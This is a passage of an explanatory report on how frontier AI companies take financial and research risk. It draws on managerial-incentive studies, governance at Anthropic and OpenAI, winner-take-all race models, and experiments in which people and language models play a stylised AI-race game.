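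With an informative trial, the company should prefer long shots. An idea with a 1% chance of being worth $50bn has the same average payoff before costs as an idea certain to bring in $0.5bn. But with the trial, the long shot is worth $0.47bn, while the certain idea is worth nothing because it would never justify a $1bn run.

These gains shrink quickly if the trial is unreliable. If it gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the original idea is worth $0.12bn. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the trial no longer pays for itself. A trial could give the wrong answer if a method improves small models but not large ones. Better ways to predict a large model's performance would therefore make a company more willing to try unlikely ideas, even if its attitude to risk stayed the same.

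The right to stop is also worth less if the company has already promised to pay for the computing power, and stopping cannot undo harm a model has already caused.

### Why venture funds accept many failures

A venture fund that buys shares in start-ups can lose no more than it invests in each. Suppose each start-up has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is 2.5 times the investment. Start-ups that each had an 80% chance of doubling the investment, and otherwise returned nothing, would fail far less often but return only 1.6 times the investment on average.

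The fund needs many investments to make the riskier strategy dependable. If it backs one start-up, it has a 95% chance of losing everything. If it backs 30 independent ones, it has a 79% chance of at least one success, and a single success returns 1.7 times the whole fund. Spreading the money protects the fund less if the start-ups all depend on demand for AI.

The fund can also stop paying for failures. If it gives all 30 start-ups $10m at once, it spends $300m. If it first gives each $1m, then another $9m to the five that make the most progress, it spends $75m. It keeps the same winners if early progress is a reliable guide, but noisy early results could lead it to drop the one company that would have paid for all the others. The start-ups it stops funding may then be short of money, which gives them their own reason to gamble.

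## Do managers and founders take the risks that owners want?

Managers and founders often take less risk than diversified owners want, because they may lose their fortune, job and reputation if the company fails, while a diversified shareholder would lose only a small part of her savings. Others take more risk than owners want, because they overestimate their chances or want something besides money. At some frontier AI companies, the owners have very little power to correct either tendency.

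### Why a manager with shares is cautious

A company could make its manager indifferent to its risks by paying her a fixed salary, but she would then gain nothing from working harder. Owners therefore usually give her shares as well. The shares expose her to idiosyncratic risk, meaning risk specific to the company. The owners have diversified this risk away, but she can't, because top executives aren't allowed to bet against their own company's shares.

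Panousi and Papanikolaou (2011), in *Investment, Idiosyncratic Risk, and Ownership*, model this conflict. A company that invests K earns X√K, where X has an average of μ and a variance of σ², and all of the uncertainty is particular to the company. The manager owns a fraction λ of the company and has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of ρ. Money in a riskless asset grows by a factor of R. The manager chooses to invest

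K = (μ / (2R + λσ²/ρ))².

Diversified shareholders would choose (μ/2R)², which is the manager's formula without the term λσ²/ρ. That term grows with the manager's stake and with the uncertainty, and shrinks as her risk tolerance rises.

Suppose μ is 20, R is 1, the manager's risk tolerance is $10m, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. Shareholders want the company to invest $100m, however uncertain the result. The manager invests less:

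| Manager's share of the company | Investment if σ = 10 | Investment if σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $99m | $96m |
| 1% | $91m | $69m |
| 5% | $64m | $25m |
| 20% | $25m | $4m |

A manager who owns 5% of the company cuts investment by more than half when σ doubles, while one who owns 0.1% hardly changes it. At $25m of investment, the company's expected profit is $75m instead of $100m.

### Blame for failure

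Managers also have career reasons to be cautious, because a failed project is easier to notice than the profit a company missed by never starting a project. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk*, by Koller, Lovallo and Williams, argues that many companies hold individuals responsible for the results of single projects, even when those results depended on events outside the company's control.

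McKinsey's *A bias against investment?* describes a survey that asked executives what chance of loss they would accept on an investment that could gain $400m or lose $100m. A risk-neutral executive would accept any chance up to 80%. Most respondents set their limit between 1% and 20%. With exponential utility, a limit of 20% implies a risk tolerance of about $62m, far below what Smith recommends for a large company. The question was hypothetical, but the answers fit the low risk tolerances that decision analysts have recorded.

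Suppose a company could make ten independent investments of this kind, each run by a different manager and each with a 50% chance of failing. The company would have only about a 1% chance of losing money overall. If it punishes each failure, its managers may turn down investments that together would have carried almost no risk for the company.

### Evidence from listed companies

Panousi and Papanikolaou tested their model on American listed companies between 1970 and 2005. They measured idiosyncratic risk as the volatility in a company's share price that was not due to market or industry movements. Companies typically invested about 10% of their capital stock a year, but they invested 1 to 1.75 percentage points less after idiosyncratic risk rose by one standard deviation.

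The response depended on how much of the company its managers owned. In the fifth of companies with the largest managerial stakes, where the median stake was 17.4%, investment fell by 1.5 to 2 points. In the fifth of companies with the smallest stakes, where the median was 0.06%, the fall was at most 0.4 points and not statistically significant. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, companies with larger managerial stakes cut investment by 8% of their capital stock, compared with 2% at companies with more diversified owners.

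Companies whose managers own large stakes tend to be smaller and to have more trouble raising money, which also gives them reason to be cautious. The pattern remained when Panousi and Papanikolaou compared companies of similar size with similar financial constraints. News about a company's investments may also make its share price volatile, so they also measured risk by how much a company depended on a few customers, and again found that riskier companies invested less. But the managers' stakes weren't randomly assigned, so some other difference between the companies could still explain part of the result.

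*Playing it Safe?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2014) comes closer to an experiment. During the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A hostile buyer usually replaces the manager, so these laws protected managers who ignored their shareholders' wishes. Because many companies incorporate in one state and operate in another, the paper could compare companies that operated in the same industry and state but were subject to different takeover laws.

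Managers used the protection to reduce risk. Their companies' share price volatility fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about 5%, and their cash holdings rose by 13%. They also made 27% more acquisitions, and two-thirds of the extra deals took the company into a new industry. Investors disliked these deals, and the buyers' shares lost an average of 1.2% relative to what the market's movements would have predicted.

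Acquisitions alone don't reveal a manager's attitude to risk. In *Financial Policies and Internal Governance with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, Chen and Lambrecht cite a study by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri in which more risk-tolerant chief executives made more acquisitions. In this case, the mix of buyers and targets suggests caution. The targets were often large businesses with plenty of cash. The increase in acquisitions came from companies with weak cash flow or heavy debts. If the managers had wanted to build empires, those with the most cash to spend should have bought the most. The increase also came from managers with large stakes in their companies, and was strongest among chief executives under 55, who had longer careers to protect. Managers who bought more were less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

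### Do stock options make managers bolder?

Paying managers in options can make them more cautious, even though an option is worth more when the share price varies more.

Suppose a share costs $100 and a project would move its price to $150 or $50 with equal odds. If the manager's options expire soon and let her buy shares at $100, each is worth nothing without the project and an average of $25 with it, so she has good reason to go ahead. But if she received her options long ago, when the company was small, they may let her buy at $20. Each is worth $80 now and would be worth $130 or $30 after the project. She would bear the full $50 fall on each option, and the options' value changes by 63% when the share price changes by 50%. If most of her wealth is in such options, she might be more cautious than if she held shares of the same value.

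It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because boards may grant more options when a company has promising risky projects. *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) avoids this problem by studying boards that set grants for several years at a time. Some chief executives received options of the same total value each year, until the value jumped at the start of a new plan. Shue and Townsend used the length of each plan to predict when the next would start, so a last-minute change by the board could not distort the result.

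They also studied chief executives who received the same number of options each year. Those grants became more valuable when share prices rose across the industry, while grants of a fixed value did not. The two comparisons gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of a company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%.

Shue and Townsend found that most of the increase came from borrowing, with little effect on investment. An options grant may therefore lead a manager to take on more debt for the same business instead of trying a more ambitious project. They also found some sign of a stronger effect in technology companies, where managers may have more ways to take risks. Panousi and Papanikolaou's results are more favourable to options, since investment fell in response to idiosyncratic risk only where managers' pay gave them little protection from losses.

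Debt makes shares riskier for managers as well as owners. In *Measuring Investment Distortions when Risk-Averse Managers Decide Whether to Undertake Risky Projects*, Parrino, Poteshman and Weisbach used data from listed companies to calibrate a model of managers at indebted companies. In the model, managers paid in shares preferred safe projects even when risky ones could benefit shareholders at the lenders' expense. This may be another reason, besides pressure from banks, why the most indebted oil companies in Gilje's study explored less.

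### Exchanging one risk for another

A cautious manager can also change the kind of risk her company takes without changing the total. She can usually protect herself from market-wide losses by betting against the market, but she can't bet against her own company. *Entrepreneurial Incentives in Stock Market Economies* (Acharya and Bisin, 2002) shows that this gives her a reason to replace company-specific (idiosyncratic) risk with market-wide (systematic) risk, although diversified owners want the opposite.

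Suppose two projects have the same expected profit and each would give the company's shares a standard deviation of 30%. The first project's risk is unrelated to anything else, and the second's comes entirely from the market. A manager with $10m in shares would have to bear the first risk, but she could offset the second by selling an index fund short, which makes money when the fund falls. An investor who owned 100 such companies would have a portfolio with a standard deviation of 3% if the companies all chose the first kind of project and 30% if they all chose the second.

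The share price partly discourages this, because investors pay less for a company with more systematic risk. A founder who plans to sell shares therefore loses money by adding it. In the model, companies still take on more systematic risk than they would if managers could commit to a choice in advance. Acharya and Bisin conclude that owners should give managers smaller stakes when the technology is heavily exposed to shared risks.

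The argument is theoretical, and founders may not hedge in this way. If they do, AI companies have a reason to make similar bets. A founder whose company built more data centres along with everyone else would be exposed mainly to demand for AI, which she could offset by betting against other AI shares. She couldn't offset the risk of pursuing an unusual method. A manager may also escape much of the blame for failing if all her rivals fail too. If AI companies did make similar bets, investors would find it harder to diversify by buying shares in several of them.

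### Overconfidence

Founders and company leaders are not a random sample of the population, and some seem to err toward boldness. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate's *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) identifies overconfident chief executives by how long they hold their stock options. An executive with most of her wealth in one company should exercise her options once they are valuable, sell the shares and diversify. If she keeps the options for years, she probably expects the share price to keep rising.

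Investment depended more on available cash at companies with these overconfident leaders. Malmendier and Tate argue that such a leader thinks investors undervalue her company, so she is reluctant to sell them shares. She invests too much when the company has enough cash and cuts back when it would have to raise more. An executive might also keep her stock options because she likes risk or knows of good news, so the measure doesn't fully separate beliefs from preferences.

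Start-up founders take risks that look unattractive even to someone who knows the true odds. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), Robert Hall and Susan Woodward studied American founders backed by venture capital. The founders received an average of $5.8m when their companies went public or were sold, but almost three-quarters received nothing. For a moderately risk-averse person, founding a company was worth barely more than taking a salaried job.

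A simplified version shows why. Suppose a founder with $1m has a 25% chance of making $23.2m and otherwise makes nothing, for an average of $5.8m. Her risk tolerance is half her wealth, well above the median of about one-seventh in Barsky's survey, and grows as she gets richer. This chance is still worth only about $0.32m to her, and a few years on a low salary could easily cost her more than that. A venture fund that backed many such founders would value each chance at close to the $5.8m average.

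Those who start companies anyway must be unusually willing to take risks, unusually optimistic, or drawn by something other than money. The difference matters for a frontier AI company because a founder who tolerates risk will respond to bad news about the odds, while an overconfident one may not believe it.

### How rich founders see the gamble

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake was worth about $20bn at the $83 share price in the initial public offering that Anthropic completed in November (Anthropic, 2026). Lichtenberg's figures imply that this was about 1.4% of a company worth roughly $1.4tn.

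Suppose a founder has nearly all her wealth in Anthropic and a risk tolerance of one-sixth of that wealth. By Smith's rule, she would want the company to have a risk tolerance of about $230bn. She would value the 10% chance of $12bn at $1.17bn and choose it over a sure $1bn, just as a diversified shareholder would. A founder whose wealth is concentrated in a company this large has little reason to refuse a gamble of that size.

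Suppose a strategy would either double the company's value or destroy it. With exponential utility, the founder would need about a 99.8% chance of success to accept it, while a shareholder who wants the company's risk tolerance to be ten times its value would need only a 52.5% chance.

The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A founder who thinks that every donated dollar does the same amount of good is risk-neutral about the shares she has pledged. That belief is plausible for a single donor whose gifts are small compared with the causes she supports, but less so for seven donors whose pledges were worth about $112bn in total at the offering price and will rise and fall together. If they support similar causes, the last few billion dollars will probably do less good than the first.

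Employees with most of their savings in company shares are in a similar position but have much less to fall back on. They don't usually choose the company's strategy, but leaders have to consider what employees will tolerate, because rivals would gladly hire them.

### Who controls Anthropic

The founders don't need a large stake to keep control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October prospectus, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven founders holds this share. According to Lichtenberg, a founder keeps her say over it even if she gives away 98% of her other shares. Anthropic warns in the filing that members of the public who buy ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

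As a founder gives away shares but keeps her voting power, she bears less of the loss from a failed gamble but can still approve it. If she cared only about money, her preferences for the company would move closer to risk neutrality. But she would also have less money at stake in each decision, so her other aims would count for more.

Seven founders may also take different risks from one. Chen and Lambrecht cite experiments in which groups' attitudes to risk varied less than individuals', and members with middling views had the most influence. A single very bold founder might therefore have less influence at Anthropic than at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares. Unless most of Anthropic's founders agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

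Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' control. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose four of its seven directors. The founders' share determines who gets the other three seats. The trustees' own wealth gives them no reason to seek or avoid financial risk, which removes the problem that Panousi and Papanikolaou studied. But nothing in their pay rewards them for getting a decision right. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

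Anthropic says it wanted the Trust because being a public benefit corporation doesn't make its directors directly accountable to outsiders affected by their decisions. The Trust can replace directors who neglect the mission, but this is a slow way to influence a particular decision. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that would send a decision about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

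The Trust may also be weaker than its seats suggest. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members in October 2026 included Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a national security think tank. They are well qualified to judge financial risk and dealings with government, but would probably depend on the company's own researchers to tell them how dangerous a model was.

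### OpenAI's foundation and its staff

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business and can appoint or remove any of its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough.

If the foundation's wealth is almost all in its OpenAI stake, it is as poorly diversified as a founder. A foundation that wanted a reliable income for its charitable work should then be more cautious than OpenAI's other investors. Yet many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, said of their position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

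In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that directors can't easily use their legal power to overrule a chief executive if the staff would leave with him. They still could, although the foundation's powers have since become more explicit. An independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust and not a disagreement about safety, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous project.

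### Can investors steer these companies?

The investors' main power is to refuse to provide more money or to charge more for it. Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public benefit status. Even if they did, the company found buyers for 1.127 billion shares, for about $94bn, although those buyers would have almost no influence over it.

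Investors may not have minded founders' control, since they have had little financial reason to insist on votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founders' control is good for shareholders, because the founders of the most promising companies can demand it most easily.

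Withholding money puts the most pressure on a company that needs it soon. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had about $131bn on hand before the offering, though it has promised to spend several times that on computing power. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power, and they could probably gain more influence by negotiating their supply contracts than by attending a shareholders' meeting.

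Investors can also put pressure on the safeguards. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked state attorneys general to relax the terms agreed in October 2025. Investors could bring this about without winning a vote, as long as OpenAI needed their money.

Investors therefore have some influence over how much money these companies can spend, but much less over what they do with it. Anyone who derives an AI company's attitude to risk from its shareholders' portfolios needs a further reason to think that the company's leaders share that attitude.

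### Leaders who want more than money

Some leaders may care more about building the most capable AI first, or about how AI affects the world, than about profit. Risk neutrality then has no clear meaning until we say what the leader is trying to maximise.

Suppose a steady research plan would add $50bn to a company's value for certain and give it a 10% chance of being first. A bold plan has a 20% chance of adding $200bn and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds $40bn on average. It also gives the company a 30% chance of being first. A leader who cares only about money chooses the steady plan, whether she is risk-neutral or risk-averse. Now suppose she would give up $100bn of the company's value to be first. She chooses the bold plan, because the extra 20 percentage points in her chance of being first are worth $20bn to her, and the plan adds only $10bn less on average. An outsider who counted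 only the money would conclude that she was seeking risk, although she is risk-neutral.

A wish to shape AI's effects can make the same person bold in one situation and cautious in another. Suppose a leader believes that she can influence how the industry treats safety only while her company is training frontier models, and that the next model will cost $10bn. If she has $5bn and no other way to raise money, she will accept a 40% chance of doubling it and a 60% chance of losing it all, even though this bet loses $1bn on average. If she has $12bn, she will refuse a coin flip that wins $10bn or loses $3bn, even though it gains $3.5bn on average. Both choices maximise her chance of staying at the frontier, but no single level of risk tolerance would predict both.

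## How does a race for first place change the choice of risk?

When only the winner of a race is rewarded, a close second is worth no more than last place, so even a risk-neutral company has to consider how widely its results vary. A company that is behind may choose a method that is worse on average if it offers some chance of overtaking the leader.

### A prize for the winner alone

Suppose the leader stands at 1 and the follower at 0, and the follower has one move left. A safe method moves the follower up or down by 0.5 with equal odds, so the follower always loses. A risky method moves it up by 1.7 or down by 2.3, also with equal odds. The risky method sets the follower back by 0.3 on average but gives it a 50% chance of winning. If the prize is $10bn, the safe method is worth nothing and the risky method is worth $5bn on average. The follower is risk-neutral about money, but someone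 who measured only its technical progress would conclude that it was seeking risk.

In most markets, companies that don't come first still earn money. Suppose each unit of progress also earns the company $10bn, whether or not it is ahead. The wild method then earns the follower $3bn less on average, before any bonus for first place, so the follower should use it only if that bonus is more than $6bn. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell frontier models at the same time, so the leader does not currently take the whole market. But a company that expects AI to speed up its own research may think that a small lead will become permanent, and would then expect a much larger bonus.

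Variance can also help a company that is level with several rivals. If ten equal companies compete and one doubles its standard deviation, its chance of finishing first rises from 10% to about 24%, assuming that results follow a bell curve. It has to beat the best of nine rivals, which an average result rarely does. If only two companies compete and their average results are the same, a wider spread doesn't change either one's chance of finishing first.

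*Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models a winner-take-all contest in which each player gambles privately until she stops or goes bankrupt, and whoever stops with the most money wins. Players gamble even when the odds are against them. Their average losses are largest when the odds are only slightly unfavourable, presumably because they stop sooner when the odds are worse.

### When leaders gamble too

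A competitor that is behind in a race may take more risk because it has little to lose. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in an endless research race chooses a safe technology and the laggard chooses a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches a similar result for a two-stage race. The follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average, while the leader invests more.

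How much risk a player takes depends on the size of the lead. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004) models two players who can change the variance of the gap between them but not its average. Each earns more the further ahead she is, up to a limit. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon pulls well ahead.

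A leader can also protect itself by copying its rival. Suppose the leader in the opening example can either stay at 1 or use the same wild method, which works for both companies or for neither. The table gives the leader's chance of winning:

| | Follower uses the safe method | Follower uses the wild method |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stays at 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Leader uses the wild method | 50% | 100% |

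The leader wants to match the follower's choice, and the follower wants to avoid a match. If they choose at the same moment, each does best to pick at random with equal odds, and the leader wins 75% of the time. The leader wants to keep the gap steady, so it sometimes has to gamble rather than play safe.

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) finds this pattern in a longer race between two labs with fixed budgets. If one research path is slightly more promising, a leader that is well ahead takes it more often, while the laggard more often takes the other path to differ from the leader. The leader's advantage therefore tends to grow. If one path is much better, both labs take it. The argument depends on there being only two labs. Cabral compares the race to competitive sailing, where the leading boat can shadow a single rival but has no simple strategy against several.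 Frontier AI has several competitors, so a leading company can't protect itself by copying just one of them.

A leader may also gamble to make its rival give up. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two contestants who pay to stay in a race that, at any moment, only the one in front can win. A contestant who falls too far behind drops out. Until then, the follower always uses the risky method, however poor the method's average progress. Without that method, the follower would quit as soon as it fell slightly behind.

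The leader's choice depends on how good the risky method is. Suppose the prize is $10bn, staying in the race costs $0.5bn a year, the leader would take five years on average to win, and the interest rate is 5%. The safe method advances a contestant by one unit a year. The risky method's progress over a year has a standard deviation of one unit. Liu's formula then gives these results:

- If the risky method averages one unit a year or less, the leader never uses it.
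- If it averages between 1 and about 1.22 units, the leader uses it only when the follower is close to quitting.
- If it averages more than that, the leader always uses it.

In the middle case, the leader would not find the risky method worthwhile without a rival. But when the follower is about to quit, a little more progress would win the race, and a bad result would still leave the leader well ahead.

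### Research that is too risky or too similar

A race can also lead companies to choose research that is bad for everyone else. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that competing companies may choose projects that are too risky and too similar.

Companies in a race can choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of $10bn, which they split if both succeed. Method A has a 50% chance of working, and it works for both companies or for neither. Method B has a 30% chance, independent of A. If both companies choose A, each expects $2.5bn. A company that switched to B would expect only $2.25bn, so both stay with A. Yet the chance that at least one company succeeds would rise from 50% to 65% if one of them used B. A company that duplicates its rival's work gains mostly by taking half of a prize the rival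 would have won anyway.

This example assumes that the companies are level. A follower that would lose a tie gains nothing from copying, so it would choose B.

Companies can take too much risk when a slightly better product wins the whole market. Suppose a familiar design has a quality of 10 for certain, while a new design has a 60% chance of a quality of 11 and a 40% chance of being useless. The new design beats the familiar one 60% of the time. Against a rival that also tries a new design, it wins 42% of the time, while the familiar design would win 40%. Both companies therefore choose the new design, whatever each expects the other to do. Customers then get an average quality of 9.2, compared with 10.6 if one company had kept the familiar design.

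Companies that work together may avoid some of these effects of a race. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2022) studies companies with limited money that each choose a set of projects. A joint venture lets them drop duplicate projects and spend the savings on other approaches, which can make a discovery more likely. Joint ventures improve innovation when competition in the product market is weak or outside money is expensive.

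### Whether caution reduces spending

*Risk Aversion in Contests* (Skaperdas and Gan, 1995) shows that how risk aversion affects a company's spending to win depends on whether losers bear the cost of their effort. If limited liability spares them that cost, the more risk-averse contestant always has the better chance of winning. If losers also lose what they spent, there is no general rule about who is more likely to win.

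Suppose two companies compete for $10bn, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. One is risk-neutral, and the other has exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $10bn.

| Who pays for the effort | Risk-neutral company spends | Cautious company spends | Cautious company's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | $3.5bn | $3.9bn | 53% |
| Both companies | $2.5bn | $2.3bn | 47% |

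When only the winner pays, spending more reduces the profit from winning but costs the loser nothing. A cautious company puts less value on the last few billion dollars of a large profit, so it is more willing to give them up for a better chance of winning. When the winner and the loser both pay, each extra dollar also deepens the loss if the company fails, which makes a cautious company less willing to spend.

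In other models, risk-averse players may spend more even when everyone pays. They dislike putting money at risk, but they also dislike losing the prize, and spending more makes losing less likely. Ireland (2004) finds that risk aversion lowers total spending in a contest, though the more risk-averse players may be the more aggressive. Skaperdas and Gan find that risk aversion makes no difference when contestants share the prize according to their effort, because they no longer face a gamble.

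*Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments* gives the example of a new golfer whose sponsor covers her expenses in return for a share of any winnings. A founder racing with investors' money is in a similar position, though she may also lose years of work. Her dislike of risk could therefore make her company spend more on the race.

### People in an AI race game

These models assume that contestants calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment in which 340 people recruited online completed the AI race described earlier. In that race, Unsafe development moves a company forward one and a half steps, and Safe development moves it forward one.

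A player earned 1 point a round if both players chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out her earnings. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. The loser faced no such risk and kept her points from each round.

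The table shows a player's average points if both players make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, a risk-neutral player limited to these choices should play Safe if she expects her rival to play Safe, and Unsafe if she expects Unsafe. Her decision therefore depends on her beliefs about her rival as well as on the danger.

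The level of risk had only a limited effect on people's behaviour. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, which they had planned to compare. They added the 10% group later.

Participants who were more willing to take risks were not more likely to play Unsafe either. The experiment measured this willingness before the race by having each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

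The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was her rival's previous move. The odds that she chose it were about 2.3 times as high if her rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to take more risk is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised her odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move someone from 50% to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the relationship reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance.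 The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

A company board faces a very different decision. Participants chose alone, within two minutes, for a bonus of at most £5. Directors discuss decisions as a group and can ask for evidence, but they may not know what their rivals are doing. Players can also lose the race and still score fairly well. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe can play Safe once and then Unsafe for the rest of the race. She stays half a step behind, avoids the risk and earns about 17 points on average, compared with 7 if she had matched her rival from the start. A company that loses an AI race may have no such income.

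The finding that people respond to what their rivals do is the most likely to carry over to boardrooms, because it does not depend on the exact stakes. But the effect could be much larger or smaller there. A board that learned of a rival's shortcuts only months later might respond less, and one whose company was about to run out of money might respond more.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared 340 of the human game records with 60 from each of seven AI language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

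Players with similar averages could behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next one. In the human data, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of players' choices, while the gap between the players accounted for 14%. The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini-3-Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level.

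The researchers also ran races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in front or tied for first and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that companies gamble when they fall behind. But when its instructions described the company's executive as bold, it chose Unsafe more often in front than in last place. This may be because a player that often chooses Unsafe moves faster, and so is more likely to be in front when the researchers measure its position, rather than because being in front made it bolder.

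Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious of six levels to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no correlation with unsafe play. The two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured people's attitudes before the race but told the models which attitude to adopt.

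The models may also not have understood what they were choosing. The main comprehension test used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each move, without changing the game, raised its unsafe play from 52% to 61%. If a model can't work out what a gamble is worth, its choices are poor evidence of its attitude to risk and even poorer evidence of how a company's directors would choose.

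## What do AI companies' computing commitments show about their attitude to risk?

AI companies' computing commitments show how much demand they are preparing for, but not whether they like or dislike risk. A company that buys less than its rivals may be risk-averse, but it may also expect slower growth or have more to lose if it cannot pay. Anthropic is the easiest to study because its chief executive has publicly explained his reasoning and its prospectus describes its contracts.

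### Amodei's case for buying less

In February 2026, Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's caution to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He was at least 90% sure that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", a vast number of AI systems as able as Nobel Prize winners. He had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take only one to three years. He was less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, but he could imagine a delay of up to five years.

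His argument for limiting Anthropic's purchases has four steps:

1. It takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so in early 2026 the company had to choose its computing power for 2027.
2. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $100m in 2023, $1bn in 2024 and $9bn to $10bn in 2025. If that continued, it would reach $100bn a year by the end of 2026 and $1tn by the end of 2027.
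3. A company that trusted this trend could order $1tn of computing power a year from the end of 2027. Over five years, that would come to $5tn.
4. If the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the company would go bankrupt.

With a one-year delay, the company would have revenue of $100bn a year and a computing bill of $1tn. With fivefold growth, its revenue would be $250bn. Amodei therefore preferred to buy enough computing to support revenue in the hundreds of billions and accept that he might have to turn customers away.

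He also said that revenue of $800bn instead of $1tn would bankrupt the company. That is true only if it spends all its expected revenue on computing. Later in the interview, he described a company that pays $100bn for computing power and earns $150bn. At that ratio, a company that expected $1tn would order about $667bn of computing power, which it could pay for out of $800bn but not out of $100bn. His point about a one-year delay therefore still holds.

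### Patel's objection

Patel thought this caution made sense for someone who expected slower progress, but not for Amodei. Patel said he would happily buy $5tn of computing power if a data centre could soon do the work of a country of geniuses. Existing companies might be slow to hire the geniuses, but the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI.

Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, and asked whether a company would gain much more from $1tn of computing power a year than from $300bn. Patel said it would if its competitor was buying $1tn. Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He added that the industry was on course to spend trillions a year by 2028 or 2029, and that he expected trillions in revenue before 2030.

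Their disagreement is mostly about timing. Someone can be nearly certain that AI will earn trillions and still think there is only an even chance that it will do so by the time the bills are due. Patel's point about competitors is harder to answer, because a company that buys cautiously may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

### Rivals who fear buying too little

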